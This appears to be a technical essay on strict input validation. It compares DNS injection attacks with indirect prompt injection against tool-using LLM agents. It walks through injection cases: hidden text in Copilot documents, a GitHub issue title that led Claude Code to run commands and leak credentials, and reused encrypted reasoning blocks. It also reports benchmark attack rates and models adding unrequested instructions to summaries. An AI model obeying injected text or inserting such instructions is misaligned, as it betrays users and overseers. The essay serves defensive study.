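# Strict input validation against injected instructions in data read by LLM agents

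## The robustness principle, transparent channels and tool-using agents

Strict input validation means checking each incoming message against a written description of what it may contain, and rejecting any message that does not match. Programmers have long used it against injection attacks, in which an attacker hides a command in data and a later program carries it out. LLM agents now face the same danger. These programs give a large language model (LLM) tools to look things up, read files and act on a user's behalf. An agent reads text written by strangers, and it may follow a sentence in that text as an instruction. The part of a message that the attacker wants a later program or model to act on is called the payload.

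How much strict validation can protect an agent depends partly on old decisions about how Internet software should treat unexpected data. The most influential of these, the robustness principle, dates from 1980.

### The robustness principle

Under the robustness principle, a program should send strictly conforming messages and tolerate faulty ones it receives. The principle is also called Postel's law, after Jon Postel, who wrote an early version into RFC 760, *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (RFC Editor, 1980). RFCs are the numbered documents in which Internet engineers publish standards and advice. Postel wrote that an implementation should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving ...". It should take care to send well-formed datagrams, the packets in which the Internet moves data, but accept any it can interpret, including those with technical errors if the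 meaning is still clear.

Postel explained in the sentence before that different people would write the programs at the two ends of a connection and might read the specification differently. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, take this as the key to the principle's purpose. They argue that specifications are bound to have flaws, because getting a protocol into use matters more than perfecting the document, and that use reveals those flaws. In the meantime, a tolerant receiver let both sides keep working despite ambiguities that would have made connections to a strict receiver fail.

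Later versions changed the advice more than their wording suggests. The Internet Engineering Task Force's requirements for host software (IETF, 1989) paired liberal acceptance with a warning to assume a network full of malevolent senders. Under those requirements, if a protocol defines four error codes, software must not break when a fifth appears. Carpenter (1996), in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, put the rule as "Be strict when sending and tolerant when receiving", and added that a receiver in doubt should discard faulty input silently. Postel's receiver instead works out what a faulty message probably meant and processes it. Both approaches count as tolerance, but discarding a message prevents any payload in it from reaching anyone.

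### Malformed input, unknown fields and uninterpreted data

Discussions of the principle often run together three behaviours that have little to do with one another.

Accepting malformed input means processing a message even though it breaks the protocol's rules. For example, the standard for the Border Gateway Protocol, which routers use to share which addresses they can reach, once required a router to reset the whole session when a neighbour sent an invalid update. As Thomson and Schinazi recount, few implementers complied. Many routers did something milder, such as treating the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted the milder practice, with precise rules for each kind of error, so routers that followed those rules were then complying with the protocol.

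A valid message can contain fields that the receiving program doesn't recognize. For example, a shop's search service might return a name and a price for each product, then later add a description. A program that only needs the price can read it and ignore the other fields. Fowler's *Tolerant Reader* (2011) recommends that programs exchanging data over the web take only the elements they need and ignore the rest.

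A transparent channel delivers data without changing or interpreting it. One example is the Domain Name System (DNS), the distributed database that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. *Handling of Unknown DNS Resource Record (RR) Types* (Gustafsson, 2003) required DNS servers to treat the contents of any record type they do not know as unstructured binary data, and to store and transmit it without change. This was meant to help the DNS grow by letting engineers publish new types of record at once, since older servers would pass them along.

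A transparent DNS server that passes on strange bytes is following the specification rather than tolerating errors. *Clarifications to the DNS Specification* (Elz and Bush, 1997) allows any binary string, within limits on length, to serve as a name. A server could therefore enforce every DNS rule and still deliver a payload intact. Under the same document, a program that requests DNS data but can handle only certain values is "solely responsible for validating the data from the DNS" before using it. Carpenter had described the general pattern a year earlier, writing that the network's job is to move data and that everything else belongs at the edges.

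In *Injection Attacks Reloaded*, Jeitner and Shulman (2022) introduce DNS transparency as a case of the robustness principle and report that applications widely failed to check the data they received over DNS. For an application that trusts whatever arrives, a transparent channel may well have the same effect as a lenient parser, but the repair is different. A parser that accepts malformed messages can be made strict, whereas a transparent channel delivers valid bytes, so there is no leniency to remove and the receiving program needs a new check.

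### The case for tolerance and the reply

The strongest practical argument for tolerance is that services change. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product search service with two customers, an internal marketing application and a reseller's website. Both check every reply against the service's full schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields a message may have and which values each may take. When a second reseller asks for a description field, either both existing customers must update their copies of the schema to allow a field they will never read, or the provider must run two versions of the service side by side. Removing a field is no easier. The service reports whether each product is in stock, which takes a lot of work to determine, and neither customer uses the answer. Deleting the field would still break both customers, because the schema requires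 it.

Robinson offers two solutions. The provider can reserve a container in the schema for future additions and require older readers to skip anything there they do not recognise. Or each customer can do "just enough" validation, checking for the fields it uses and ignoring the rest of the message. Fowler similarly complains that code generated from a schema tends to break as soon as the provider adds a field, and advises readers to assume as little as possible about a message's layout.

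Fowler also reports his colleague Ian Cartwright's view that schema validation offers a false sense of security, but gives it only one sentence and no argument. A plausible reading is that a message can match its schema in every field and still be wrong. Such an error is a minor problem in a product catalogue and a more serious one when the system reading the message can send money.

A tolerant reader can still carefully check the fields it uses. Robinson's sample check only confirms that the catalogue number, name and price are present, but the approach also allows checking that the price is a number. Dropping an unexpected field may protect against injection about as well as rejecting the whole message, provided that the program really drops it, because a payload in a field that is never read has no effect.

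The most authoritative reply came from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that gives long-range technical advice on Internet standards, which published Thomson and Schinazi's document as RFC 9413. They find three different aims inside the word "robustness":

- **Defects.** Software should recover from bugs, its own or those of the program it is talking to, without abandoning unrelated work.
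- **Attacks.** Software should withstand input that someone has crafted to cause harm. Invalid input must not let a sender read data, change data or take actions that would otherwise be off limits.
- **The unexpected.** Software should cope with input that the specification did not foresee, by quietly discarding it or, on some readings, by guessing what the sender meant.

Thomson and Schinazi still consider protection against defects and attacks necessary. They write that tolerating unexpected input is "no longer considered best practice in all scenarios".

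They object that accepting faulty messages changes a protocol over the years. When a receiver accepts a faulty message, the programmer responsible for the sender never learns of the fault, and the faulty sender spreads. Anyone who then writes a new receiver has to accept the same fault or fail to communicate, so the fault eventually becomes a de facto part of the protocol. Their example is from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A client opens a TLS connection with a message that can list optional extensions in any order. The standard allowed the last extension to be empty, but some widely deployed servers closed the connection when it was. Nobody could replace all those servers, so client developers had to know about the bug and end the list with a non-empty extension.

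Thomson and Schinazi conclude that a protocol tends to settle in one of two states. If most existing programs are strict, a new program that breaks the rules fails at once and its programmer fixes it. If most are tolerant, the faulty program works, and every later program has to tolerate its errors. Gaynor, in *Postel's Law and the Three Ring Circus*, calls this a one-way ratchet. Receivers would have nothing to tolerate if senders followed their half of Postel's law, but senders don't, so the whole burden falls on receivers and only grows.

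The two camps disagree less about unknown fields than they seem to. Thomson and Schinazi say that people mistake extensibility for tolerance. When a specification states how a reader must handle unrecognised elements, new elements are no longer unexpected, and Robinson's reserved container is a rule of that kind. The camps mainly disagree about readers that make up their own handling where the specification gives no rule.

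RFC 9413's advice assumes that people can update the software, which is not true of every device. An earlier IETF draft had a blunter title, *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, and the final version records "broad but not unanimous" approval within the board because some engineers doubted how widely the guidance applies. Most importantly, its evidence is about interoperability, meaning whether programs can continue to communicate, and security gets only a short section. The passage on attacks covers *invalid* input, so it doesn't address an ordinary English sentence inside a valid message, which is the usual payload against an LLM agent.

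### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. Its software puts the user's task and descriptions of the available tools into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads to produce its next output. The model then outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the tool result to the context. The model produces its next output from this longer context, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

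In one task from a widely used test, the user asks an agent to invite a colleague, Dora, to a Slack workspace using the email address on her website. The agent fetches the web page, finds the address and calls the tool that sends the invitation. Because the address comes from the page rather than the user, an attacker who controls the page could change it. The attacker could also add instructions, which would enter the agent's context with the rest of the page.

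Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in data that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could plant text where the model was likely to retrieve it, whereas researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves. They compared processing untrusted text with executing arbitrary code, since the planted text could determine whether and how the application called other services.

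Older injection attacks depend on a mistake in handling a formal language. A database query has a grammar that lets a careful programmer keep data separate from the command. The text in a model's context has no such grammar, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that models lack "a formal way to distinguish instructions from data". The tolerant reader is also less safe here. A conventional program never acts on a field it ignores, but when an agent's software copies the whole tool result into the context, every field reaches the model.

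Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves to the data. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks instead of replaying a fixed one, sorts its tasks on this basis. In its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most open, 23.2% at the intermediate level, and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. The more an agent relies on outside text to learn what to do, the harder it is to tell text an attacker added from the information the agent needs.

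### Measuring attacks and defences

Much of the evidence on defences comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark built by Debenedetti and colleagues and the source of Dora's invitation. It simulates four settings: a Slack team, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each has a set of user tasks, a set of attacker goals and marked places where the attacker's text can go. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that untrusted data would naturally appear in these places, such as the body of an email, and that the attack text sits within realistic content.

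The benchmark pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs, and the four settings together made 629 pairs in 2024. Three measurements come out of a run:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task despite the attack and without harmful side effects.
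- **Attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An attacker who succeeded in 36 of the bank's 144 pairs would score 25%.

Short programs check the state of the simulated environment after each run to determine the outcome, for instance whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use another language model as the judge, because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

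Overall averages on the benchmark from 2024 and 2026 do not measure quite the same thing, because the mix of tasks has changed. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs. All the added pairs are in the office workspace, which grew from 240 pairs to 560, or from 38% of the total to 59%. *SecOPD* defines utility under attack as success at the user's task alone, so a run in which the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's counts as a success for each.

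Something other than a good defence can also cause a low attack success rate. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the logs showed that the model often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The rate was not very informative until the experimenters told the model that it had enough information to act. They also kept two counts, a strict one for completed attacks and a relaxed one that included attempts with wrong or missing details.

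*AutoDojo* shows that testing against a fixed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of more than a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. An adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the defence it faces, then got past the filter in 8.2% of cases. That was more than the standard attack had achieved without the filter, which suggests that the zero result was due more to the weakness of the standard attack than to the strength of the filter.

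Some newer tests make the trade-off harder still. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which some of the third-party instructions in the data are helpful. An agent that ignores all of these instructions will do badly on the benchmark, and an agent whose software removes all outside text before the model sees it presumably will too.

AgentDojo was not built to test strict validation, but its design suggests why validation might have trouble stopping injected instructions. In the 2024 version, every tool result reached the model as YAML, a standard structured format, so the successful attacks arrived inside well-formed messages. The attacker could also write any text they liked. Debenedetti and colleagues listed limits on the length or format of injected text as a future improvement, since real attackers might face them. A schema check can reject little in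 an email body, because the schema allows arbitrary strings there, while a date or an account number leaves an attacker much less room. A practical question about any published attack is therefore whether stricter validation would have stopped the payload at the boundary, where outside data enters the agent's software before the model reads it.

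## How DNS records carried injected strings into applications

Ordinary software follows known rules, so it is easier to judge whether stricter validation would have stopped a payload aimed at it than one aimed at a language model. Jeitner and Shulman's DNS study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021, provides a well-documented case. The attacker owns a domain, runs the server that answers queries about it, and must get the victim's software to look the domain up, for example by sending an email or trying to log in. Every reply is a genuine answer about the attacker's own domain, with the payload inside it, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything or intercept traffic.

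Four programs handle a DNS record on its way to use:

- **The nameserver** publishes the domain owner's records. Here the attacker controls it.
- **The recursive resolver** finds the right nameserver, fetches the record and keeps a copy in its cache for the next request. Internet providers, companies and services such as Google Public DNS run these resolvers.
- **The stub resolver** is a small piece of code in the operating system or programming language. It sends the application's question to the recursive resolver and turns the reply into text.
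- **The application** uses that text.

Many networks add a forwarder, such as a home router, which relays questions and answers between the stub resolver and the recursive resolver.

### Resolvers deliver the record intact

The standards leave nameservers and recursive resolvers almost no room to check what a record contains. Besides the rule on unknown record types, Gustafsson's document requires servers to preserve the contents of known types, apart from some changes due to compression, so that every server holds an identical copy. In its one-sentence security section, Gustafsson predicts that the change will neither cause new security problems nor solve old ones.

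Elz and Bush had already clarified that a server must not refuse to publish a domain's records because some client programs could not handle the names in them. An operator may configure a server to refuse, but this should not be the default.

Jeitner and Shulman tested how resolvers behave in practice, starting with a list of about 3 million open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone. They first requested harmless records of each type they planned to use and kept only the 1,328,146 resolvers, in 228 countries, that returned all of them correctly. They then queried these resolvers for records that contained characters typical of injection attacks, hosted on their own domains, and compared the responses with what they had published.

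About 96% of the resolvers, or roughly 1.28 million, delivered these records intact. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as more than 1.3 million, but that is the number tested.) The share rose to 99.6% for records that applications use to locate a service; a resolver can pass these records along without reading them. The share was lowest, at 56.1%, for an unusually long text record.

If every resolver had conformed strictly to the DNS rules, the share that delivered the payloads would have gone up.

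### Domain names and hostnames

The stub resolver is the first program on the route that has a stricter rule to enforce than the DNS's own. In the DNS, a domain name is a list of labels, each 1 to 63 bytes long, and the bytes can have any value. A hostname, which is the name of a computer, may contain only letters, digits and hyphens, with dots between the labels. So example.com is both, but a name containing a quotation mark or a line break is a legal domain name and not a hostname.

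Applications usually look names up through functions defined by POSIX, the standard for the services that Unix-like operating systems offer to programs. POSIX describes these functions as returning hostnames, so Jeitner and Shulman expect a stub resolver to check each domain name against the hostname rule before passing the name on. This expectation is partly their own interpretation. Jeitner concedes in *Resurrection of injection attacks* (2022), an article about the study on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, that the standard behind these functions does not mention validation.

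A stub resolver decodes the names in a DNS message and then validates them. The message stores each label with its length, so a label can contain a dot as an ordinary byte, whereas in text dots separate labels. A decoder that copies the bytes unchanged turns one label containing a dot into two, and the resulting name may belong to somebody else. A correct decoder puts an escape character before the dot to mark it as data. The resolver then checks the decoded name against the hostname rule and rejects it if it contains anything the rule doesn't allow.

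Jeitner and Shulman tested ten stub resolvers. Only the one in glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, checked hostnames in both forward lookups (name to address) and reverse lookups (address to name). When a name fails the check, glibc returns an error and the application never sees the name. Another C library, musl, rejected invalid names in forward lookups but let them through in reverse lookups. In their conference slides, Jeitner and Shulman report that seven of the ten resolvers misread special bytes during decoding.

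NetBSD's stub resolver escaped special characters in a name and then passed the name to the application. Jeitner and Shulman showed that this could still be unsafe by writing a web-page payload using only characters that DNS software normally leaves unescaped. DNS escaping keeps a name unambiguous to programs that read DNS text, but browsers have a different set of special characters, and the DNS library has no information about which program will read the name next. glibc's check avoids the problem because it rejects strange names instead of trying to make them safe.

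### What the applications did with the data

Jeitner and Shulman examined sixteen applications and libraries by reading source code, feeding them malformed input and running them. None validated the data it received from the DNS, and eight were exploitable. The researchers looked for popular programs that do something interesting with DNS data, not a random sample, so the result shows that the omission was common but not that it was universal. Viktor Dukhovni, a developer of the Postfix mail server, replied on a mailing list for DNS operators that Postfix checks every name it gets from a DNS lookup.

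The web browsers in the sample also skipped validation, but they avoided harm because they stored each answer under the name they had requested and ignored the other names in the reply. Jeitner and Shulman warn that this design was not chosen for security, so a later redesign could remove the protection.

Their router case involved OpenWRT, an open-source operating system for home routers. One page of its web interface lists current connections, and the router looks up the name for each address to make the list more readable. Whoever controls an address can usually decide what name that lookup returns. The researchers kept a little traffic flowing so that their address stayed on the list, and set its name to web-page code. The router's stub resolver did not check the name, and the web interface inserted it into the page. When the router's owner opened the page, the browser ran the code with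 the owner's permissions. In the demonstration, the code then replaced the router's operating software.

Either of two simple checks could have prevented this. A stub resolver that enforced the hostname rule would have rejected the name, and a web interface that escaped text for HTML would have displayed it harmlessly.

Their other main case was eduroam, which lets a visitor from one university use the Wi-Fi at another. The visitor's username includes the home university's domain, which the host university's server looks up in the DNS to find the server that can confirm the login. In the setup that Jeitner and Shulman attacked, a script then wrote the answer into the configuration of radsecproxy, the program that forwards the login request. An attacker only had to attempt a login with a username at the attacker's own domain.

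The script did not check the DNS data it received. The lookup tool it called escaped special characters, but a later formatting step in the script removed the escapes, so text from the record became lines of configuration. Depending on the text, the attacker could crash radsecproxy, tie up its processor, or direct it to a login server of the attacker's choice without the usual certificate. Redirecting it this way let the attacker onto the network without a valid account.

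Jeitner and Shulman confirmed the attacks in the lab and on eduroam networks at two research institutions and a university, and ran a harmless version against large operators. They claim in their abstract that all eduroam services are vulnerable, but these tests cannot establish that.

They also point out that programmers treat input inconsistently. Web applications typically validate the username and password that a person enters to log in to a directory service, but then accept a server name from the DNS without checking it, even though a stranger may have written that name.

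A domain owner can publish a rule saying which machines may send mail for the domain, along with an explanation for people whose mail is rejected. The explanation is a free-text field, meaning its schema allows arbitrary strings. In one of their mail cases, Jeitner and Shulman published an explanation that made libspf2, a library that mail servers use to read these rules, write past the end of its memory buffer and crash. A hostname check would not have helped, and they note that validating the record could not have prevented this either, because the explanation was in theory valid. The library mishandled legitimate input, so the fix had to be made in the library.

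### Poisoned caches and lost evidence

An attacker poisons a DNS cache by getting a resolver to store a false address under someone else's domain name. The resolver then directs everyone who looks up that name to the attacker's machine. Earlier methods generally relied on forging a reply that the resolver would accept as real. In Jeitner and Shulman's attack, resolvers received a real reply about the researchers' own domain, decoded the name incorrectly, and stored the address under a different name.

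The attack worked on 105,854 of the open resolvers, or 8.0%. The researchers counted a resolver only if it later returned the planted address for the target name. They used their own domains as targets so that nobody else would be affected.

Jeitner and Shulman found more vulnerable resolvers on the Internet than their lab tests had led them to expect. None of the eleven well-known resolver programs they tested was vulnerable, and among eleven public DNS services they found one problem, at a Verisign service that has since closed. Yet 19.2% of the vulnerable resolvers on the Internet were running BIND, one of the programs that had passed. Jeitner and Shulman concluded that some other resolver further up the chain, which they could not identify, was misreading the records. Their slides suggest forwarders, and a follow-up study by Jeitner, Shulman and colleagues lends some support to this,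 since 10 of 36 popular home routers accepted fake records because they misread special characters.

A chain of resolvers also makes the fault hard to detect later. The DNS specification advises resolvers to keep names in their original byte form. In the version studied, the Linux forwarder systemd-resolved instead converted each name to text for its cache and back to bytes when it answered. If such a program misreads a name when converting it to text, it later writes a well-formed record that has the wrong name and contains no sign of the change.

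Even glibc's hostname check would not catch a name that has already been misread, because the result may be somebody's real hostname, made up entirely of letters and dots. Applications that receive text from a stub resolver with faulty decoding have the same problem, since the text does not show whether a dot separated two labels or was part of one. Strict validation works only if the check runs while the original bytes are still available, or if every earlier program decoded them correctly. About 12% of the open resolvers showed decoding faults like those in the stub resolvers.

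### Why signatures did not help

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS data. A valid signature shows that a record came from the domain's owner and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the owner is hostile. In the router and eduroam cases, the attacker owned the domain or the address and could have signed the payload like any other record. Elz and Bush wrote in 1997 that "only DNSSEC can help with deliberate attempts to subvert DNS data". That may be true of data that someone forges or alters in transit, but not of records that a hostile owner publishes.

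DNSSEC failed to stop cache poisoning in common setups, although it seems better suited to this attack, since the victim's domain may be signed and its owner never signed the planted address. The recursive resolver checked the signature on the original bytes, found it correct, and then misread the name. Forwarders further along seldom repeat the check, and Jeitner and Shulman list dnsmasq, systemd-resolved, OpenWRT and Fritz!Box home routers as not checking signatures by default. A device that checked signatures itself would presumably detect the planted record if the victim's domain was signed, which may be why Jeitner and Shulman limit their claim to common setups.

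Other protections failed for similar reasons. Resolvers put random numbers in their queries so that an outsider cannot forge a matching reply, but this attacker received the query and could answer it directly. Resolvers also discard records about domains that the answering server has no authority over, but they applied that test before the record was misread, when it still concerned the attacker's own domain. Encrypting the connection to the resolver does not help, because it protects the payload along with the rest of the traffic.

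DNSSEC also makes it harder to clean up records in transit. Changing a signed record invalidates its signature, so a resolver that removed suspicious characters would make legitimate records look forged to anyone who checked the signature.

### Which program should check

The CERT Coordination Center addressed this question 25 years before Jeitner and Shulman, in its 1996 security advisory *Corrupt Information from Network Servers*. It reported that intruders were breaking into systems by corrupting DNS data. In its example, a program looks up a hostname and puts it into a command, which lets whoever supplied the name add a command of their own. The center said that programs using the data were "ultimately responsible" for checking it, and supplied two routines for doing so. The routines also accepted underscores and slashes, which the hostname rule forbids, because people commonly used them.

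According to the same advisory, the next minor release of BIND would enforce the hostname rule itself, making machines whose names broke the rule unreachable from any site that ran it. A year later, Elz and Bush's clarifications made clients responsible for the check again.

Jeitner and Shulman see a dilemma in moving the check back into resolvers. Filtering there would protect every application at once, including those that nobody will ever fix. But it would break the standard, and some legitimate services need names that are not hostnames, such as the names with underscores in records that point to a service. A list of permitted characters strict enough to block the attacks might also block new uses of DNS, which would then have to wait for servers around the world to be upgraded. Jeitner and Shulman still offer a filtering proxy as a stopgap for operators who cannot change their applications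 or stub resolvers.

Their main advice is that applications should treat DNS data exactly like user input, even when the system function that returned it is supposed to have checked it. They argue that applications shouldn't rely on the lower layers because a DNS library cannot predict every use of the data it returns. They also want stub resolvers to enforce the hostname rule.

The researchers acknowledge that expecting applications to validate DNS records is a lot to ask. APNIC's article says that every application would need fixing and that programmers cannot anticipate all the forms a record might take. When the researchers reported the flaws, many developers did not understand the problem at first because they did not know that DNS data could contain the characters used in the injected strings.

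DNS engineers argued over Jeitner and Shulman's paper in August 2021. Dukhovni held that a DNS library should return the data accurately, and that an application expecting a particular syntax must check for it, as with any other injection risk. Tony Finch disagreed that these were simply application bugs. In his comments on the paper, he blamed unclear responsibility, saying that programmers had made different choices about who enforces the hostname rule and that the standard functions gave non-specialists little help beyond basic lookups.

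Paul Ebersman did not think recursive resolvers were the best place for the checks, but he preferred to put them there because the people who write resolvers know what is unsafe and can distribute a fix quickly. He did not expect that of application developers. Dukhovni objected that a device relying on a distant resolver loses its protection if someone impersonates that resolver and sends unchecked data. Ebersman answered that most devices already accept whatever the resolver sends.

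Andrew Sullivan suggested resolving part of the dispute by giving programmers separate functions for raw and checked data. An application that needs a hostname could then request one and get either a hostname or an error, while a new kind of service could still read arbitrary bytes. He thought it a bad idea to change what resolver functions return unless programmers got both kinds of function.

Dukhovni has the stronger argument about responsibility, because only the application knows whether a name is about to enter a web page, a command or a configuration file. But Ebersman's point about who will do the checking in practice is hard to dismiss, since none of the sixteen programs did it. The stub resolver seems the best place for the hostname check, because the rule is short, is the same for every application, and applies to functions already meant to return hostnames. The check does not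 cover other kinds of records, such as the mail explanation.

### Patches and standards since the study

By February 2022 the research had led to patches and ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). c-ares (2021), the project behind a widely used DNS library, described its flaw as missing validation of the host names that DNS servers return. MITRE's *CVE 2021 43523* (2021) covers the flaw in uClibc, the C library on the OpenWRT router. It says that "a validation step, which is expected in any stub resolver, does not occur", and lists versions of the successor uClibc-ng before 1.0.39 as affected.

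Progress on standards has been slower. Jeitner and Shulman wrote that they were starting a discussion at the IETF, but a reader named Christoph searched the usual IETF mailing lists that August and found no such discussion. Petr Špaček of the Internet Systems Consortium, which develops BIND, then asked whether anyone would write a short RFC for people who use DNS data. Špaček wanted it to explain, among other things, that the output of a resolver library is binary, may come from an attacker's server and needs a syntax check. Vladimír Čunát doubted that a new document would help much on its own, since programmers who read DNS standards would already know to be careful.

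The closest later documents address related problems. RFC 9267, published in July 2022 (RFC Editor, 2022), catalogues common errors in how DNS client software processes records, with attention to violations of the DNS specification itself. *IoT DNS Security and Privacy Guidelines*, a current IETF draft (Mishra, Losty and colleagues, 2026), gives makers of connected devices rules for stub resolvers. It covers random query numbers, caching, encryption and DNSSEC, but has no rule about hostname syntax.

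The glibc stub resolver, the only one that had passed every test, developed a fault. O'Donell (2026), in *gethostbyaddr and gethostbyaddr_r return invalid DNS hostnames*, reported that its reverse lookup applied the hostname check to the name in the question rather than the name in the answer. A returned name could therefore contain characters with a special meaning in system commands, the danger the 1996 advisory described.

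According to *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-03-23* (O'Donell, 2026), the fault affected versions 2.34 to 2.43, and no vulnerable application was known. O'Donell also writes that an attacker would need to be close by on the network or to have taken over the DNS server. That assessment looks optimistic given the 2021 measurements, in which most resolvers passed on unusual characters from any domain owner's server. The fix was to check the other variable, and O'Donell added a test with invalid names to catch the mistake if it returned.

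## How outside data reaches the model and is read as instructions

Like the applications in the DNS study, an agent that looks up a domain name receives text that a stranger may have written. Each of those applications used the text for one known purpose, such as filling in a web page or a configuration file, but an agent's software adds it to the rest of the model's input.

### From the tool to the next action

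Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a supplier's emails keep bouncing. The agent might look up the supplier's DNS records, query a mail-monitoring service through its API (the interface a service offers to other programs), and open a report the supplier sent. All three results arrive as bytes, which software has to turn into text before the model can read them.

A library or command-line tool decodes the DNS answer and returns the record. Domain owners use one type of record, the TXT record, to publish text for other programs, including the mail rules relevant here. DNS sets no syntax for that text, so a TXT record is a free-text field. A mail server looking up a mail rule can check that the text is one, but a general lookup tool can't, because it has no information about what the agent will use the record for.

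An API response is usually JSON, a format that gives each value a name and puts strings in quotation marks. A parser rejects malformed JSON and turns the rest into a data structure in memory, with exact boundaries between fields. A schema is easiest to apply at this point. The software then has to turn the structure back into text for the model to read, and the field boundaries remain only as punctuation in that text.

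Files vary the most in how their text is extracted. A plain text file needs only character decoding, whereas a PDF or word-processor document goes through an extractor, which may pick up text that a person looking at the page would not notice. Willison (2026) describes an attack using hidden text that Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Copilot could treat hidden instructions in a source document as part of the user's request and copy them into the document it was drafting. If someone later used that document as a source, Copilot could read the instructions again. A company that checked only files from outside would have missed the copy, since its own employee had written the document.

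Agents that operate a computer through its screen may receive tool results only as screenshots, and the model reads the words in the image. A schema can require an image of a certain size, but it cannot restrict the words in it.

Once the text is ready, the agent's software inserts it into the context between role markers, which label each passage as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. A tokeniser then splits the context into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. The role markers have reserved numbers. If an outsider types the characters of a marker, careful software encodes them as ordinary tokens instead of the reserved one. This is the closest the process comes to escaping, but it protects only the markers, and a word on a web page still gets the same number as the same word in the user's request.

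Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, write the agent loop as a pair of equations. After t steps, the state of the run is

Sₜ = (Tᵤ, A₁…Aₜ, O₁…Oₜ)

where Tᵤ is the user's task, each A is an action by the model (some reasoning and perhaps some tool calls), and each O is a set of tool results. The model, written π, produces the next action from this state, and the software executes the tool calls C in that action:

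Aₜ₊₁ = π(Sₜ), Oₜ₊₁ = Exec(Cₜ₊₁)

The user's task and the tool results are both inputs to π, and nothing in the equations gives the task more authority. Any extra authority the model gives it comes from training. Tool results also accumulate, so a payload that arrives at the second step is still part of the input at the ninth unless the software has removed it. Lee and colleagues point out that the user sees only the final response, not the tool calls or their results. The user therefore has little chance to notice a strange sentence in a DNS record.

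### What else enters the context

Tool results are the obvious place for a check, but the model reads text from several other sources.

| Text in the context | Who can influence it | Would a check on tool results catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | No. The software loads them before any tool runs |
| Error messages | The remote service, or the author of a program the agent runs | Only if the schema covers failures as well as successes |
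| Outside text that a template puts into the prompt | Anyone who can fill in the field | No |
| Summaries of earlier work | The model, drawing on whatever it has read | No |
| Saved reasoning from earlier steps | Whoever can replace the saved copy | No |

A tool description explains in ordinary language what the tool does and which arguments it takes. The model uses it to choose between tools, so a description is an instruction by design. The risk is small when a company writes its own tools. An agent that connects to an outside supplier's tools reads that supplier's descriptions at the start of every session, before any check on tool results can run. Lee and colleagues describe the field's standard assumption that the attacker controls the content of tool results but has no access to tool definitions. Attack success rates measured under that assumption, including AgentDojo's, therefore don't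 measure the risk from a hostile supplier. A developer can at least read the descriptions before enabling a tool and have the software refuse later changes to them.

Error messages are harder to deal with. A tool whose normal result is a single number may return a whole sentence when it fails, often with wording from the remote server. An agent also has good reason to act on an error message, which may explain how to fix the problem. A developer could allow only a fixed list of error codes and have the agent's own software supply the wording. This would work well for a weather service but less well for a coding agent, which relies on the details of unfamiliar errors to repair programs.

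Willison recounts a case in which the payload arrived through a prompt template. The developers of Cline, a coding tool, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their template put each report's title straight into the prompt, and anyone could file a report. Adnan Khan showed that a title, though only one short line, could get the agent to run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The developers were slow to respond to Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version, which did little damage.

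When an agent runs low on context space during a long task, its software has the model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI reported that some models in training had added instructions of their own to these summaries. In the run that Willison quotes, the model carried on with its task and OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour. Nobody was attacking the model, so this is only indirect evidence about injection. Still, if a summary can contain instructions that no user gave, an injected payload could presumably survive in one after the original tool result is gone. A check would therefore have to catch the payload when the tool result first arrives.

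Some AI companies return a model's reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, so that the software can send it back at the next step. Researchers found that they could move these encrypted blocks between sessions and models. By Willison's reading of their paper, models were much more likely to follow instructions placed in these blocks than instructions placed elsewhere. After telling the companies about the attacks, the researchers could not repeat them.

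### The comparison with SQL and HTML injection

Programs query databases in SQL. SQL injection happens when a program pastes outside text into a query and that text contains a character that ends the quoted string early. The database then reads the rest of the text as part of the command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the value. The database works out the command's structure before it fills in the value, so the value cannot change that structure.

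HTML has a similar fix. A few characters have a special meaning to the browser, and a program can escape them by replacing each with a code that the browser displays as the plain character. Programmers can escape data for the wrong parser, as happened in the NetBSD resolver. But a programmer who knows which parser will read the data can protect against every possible input, including attacks not yet invented, because the parser follows a fixed, published grammar.

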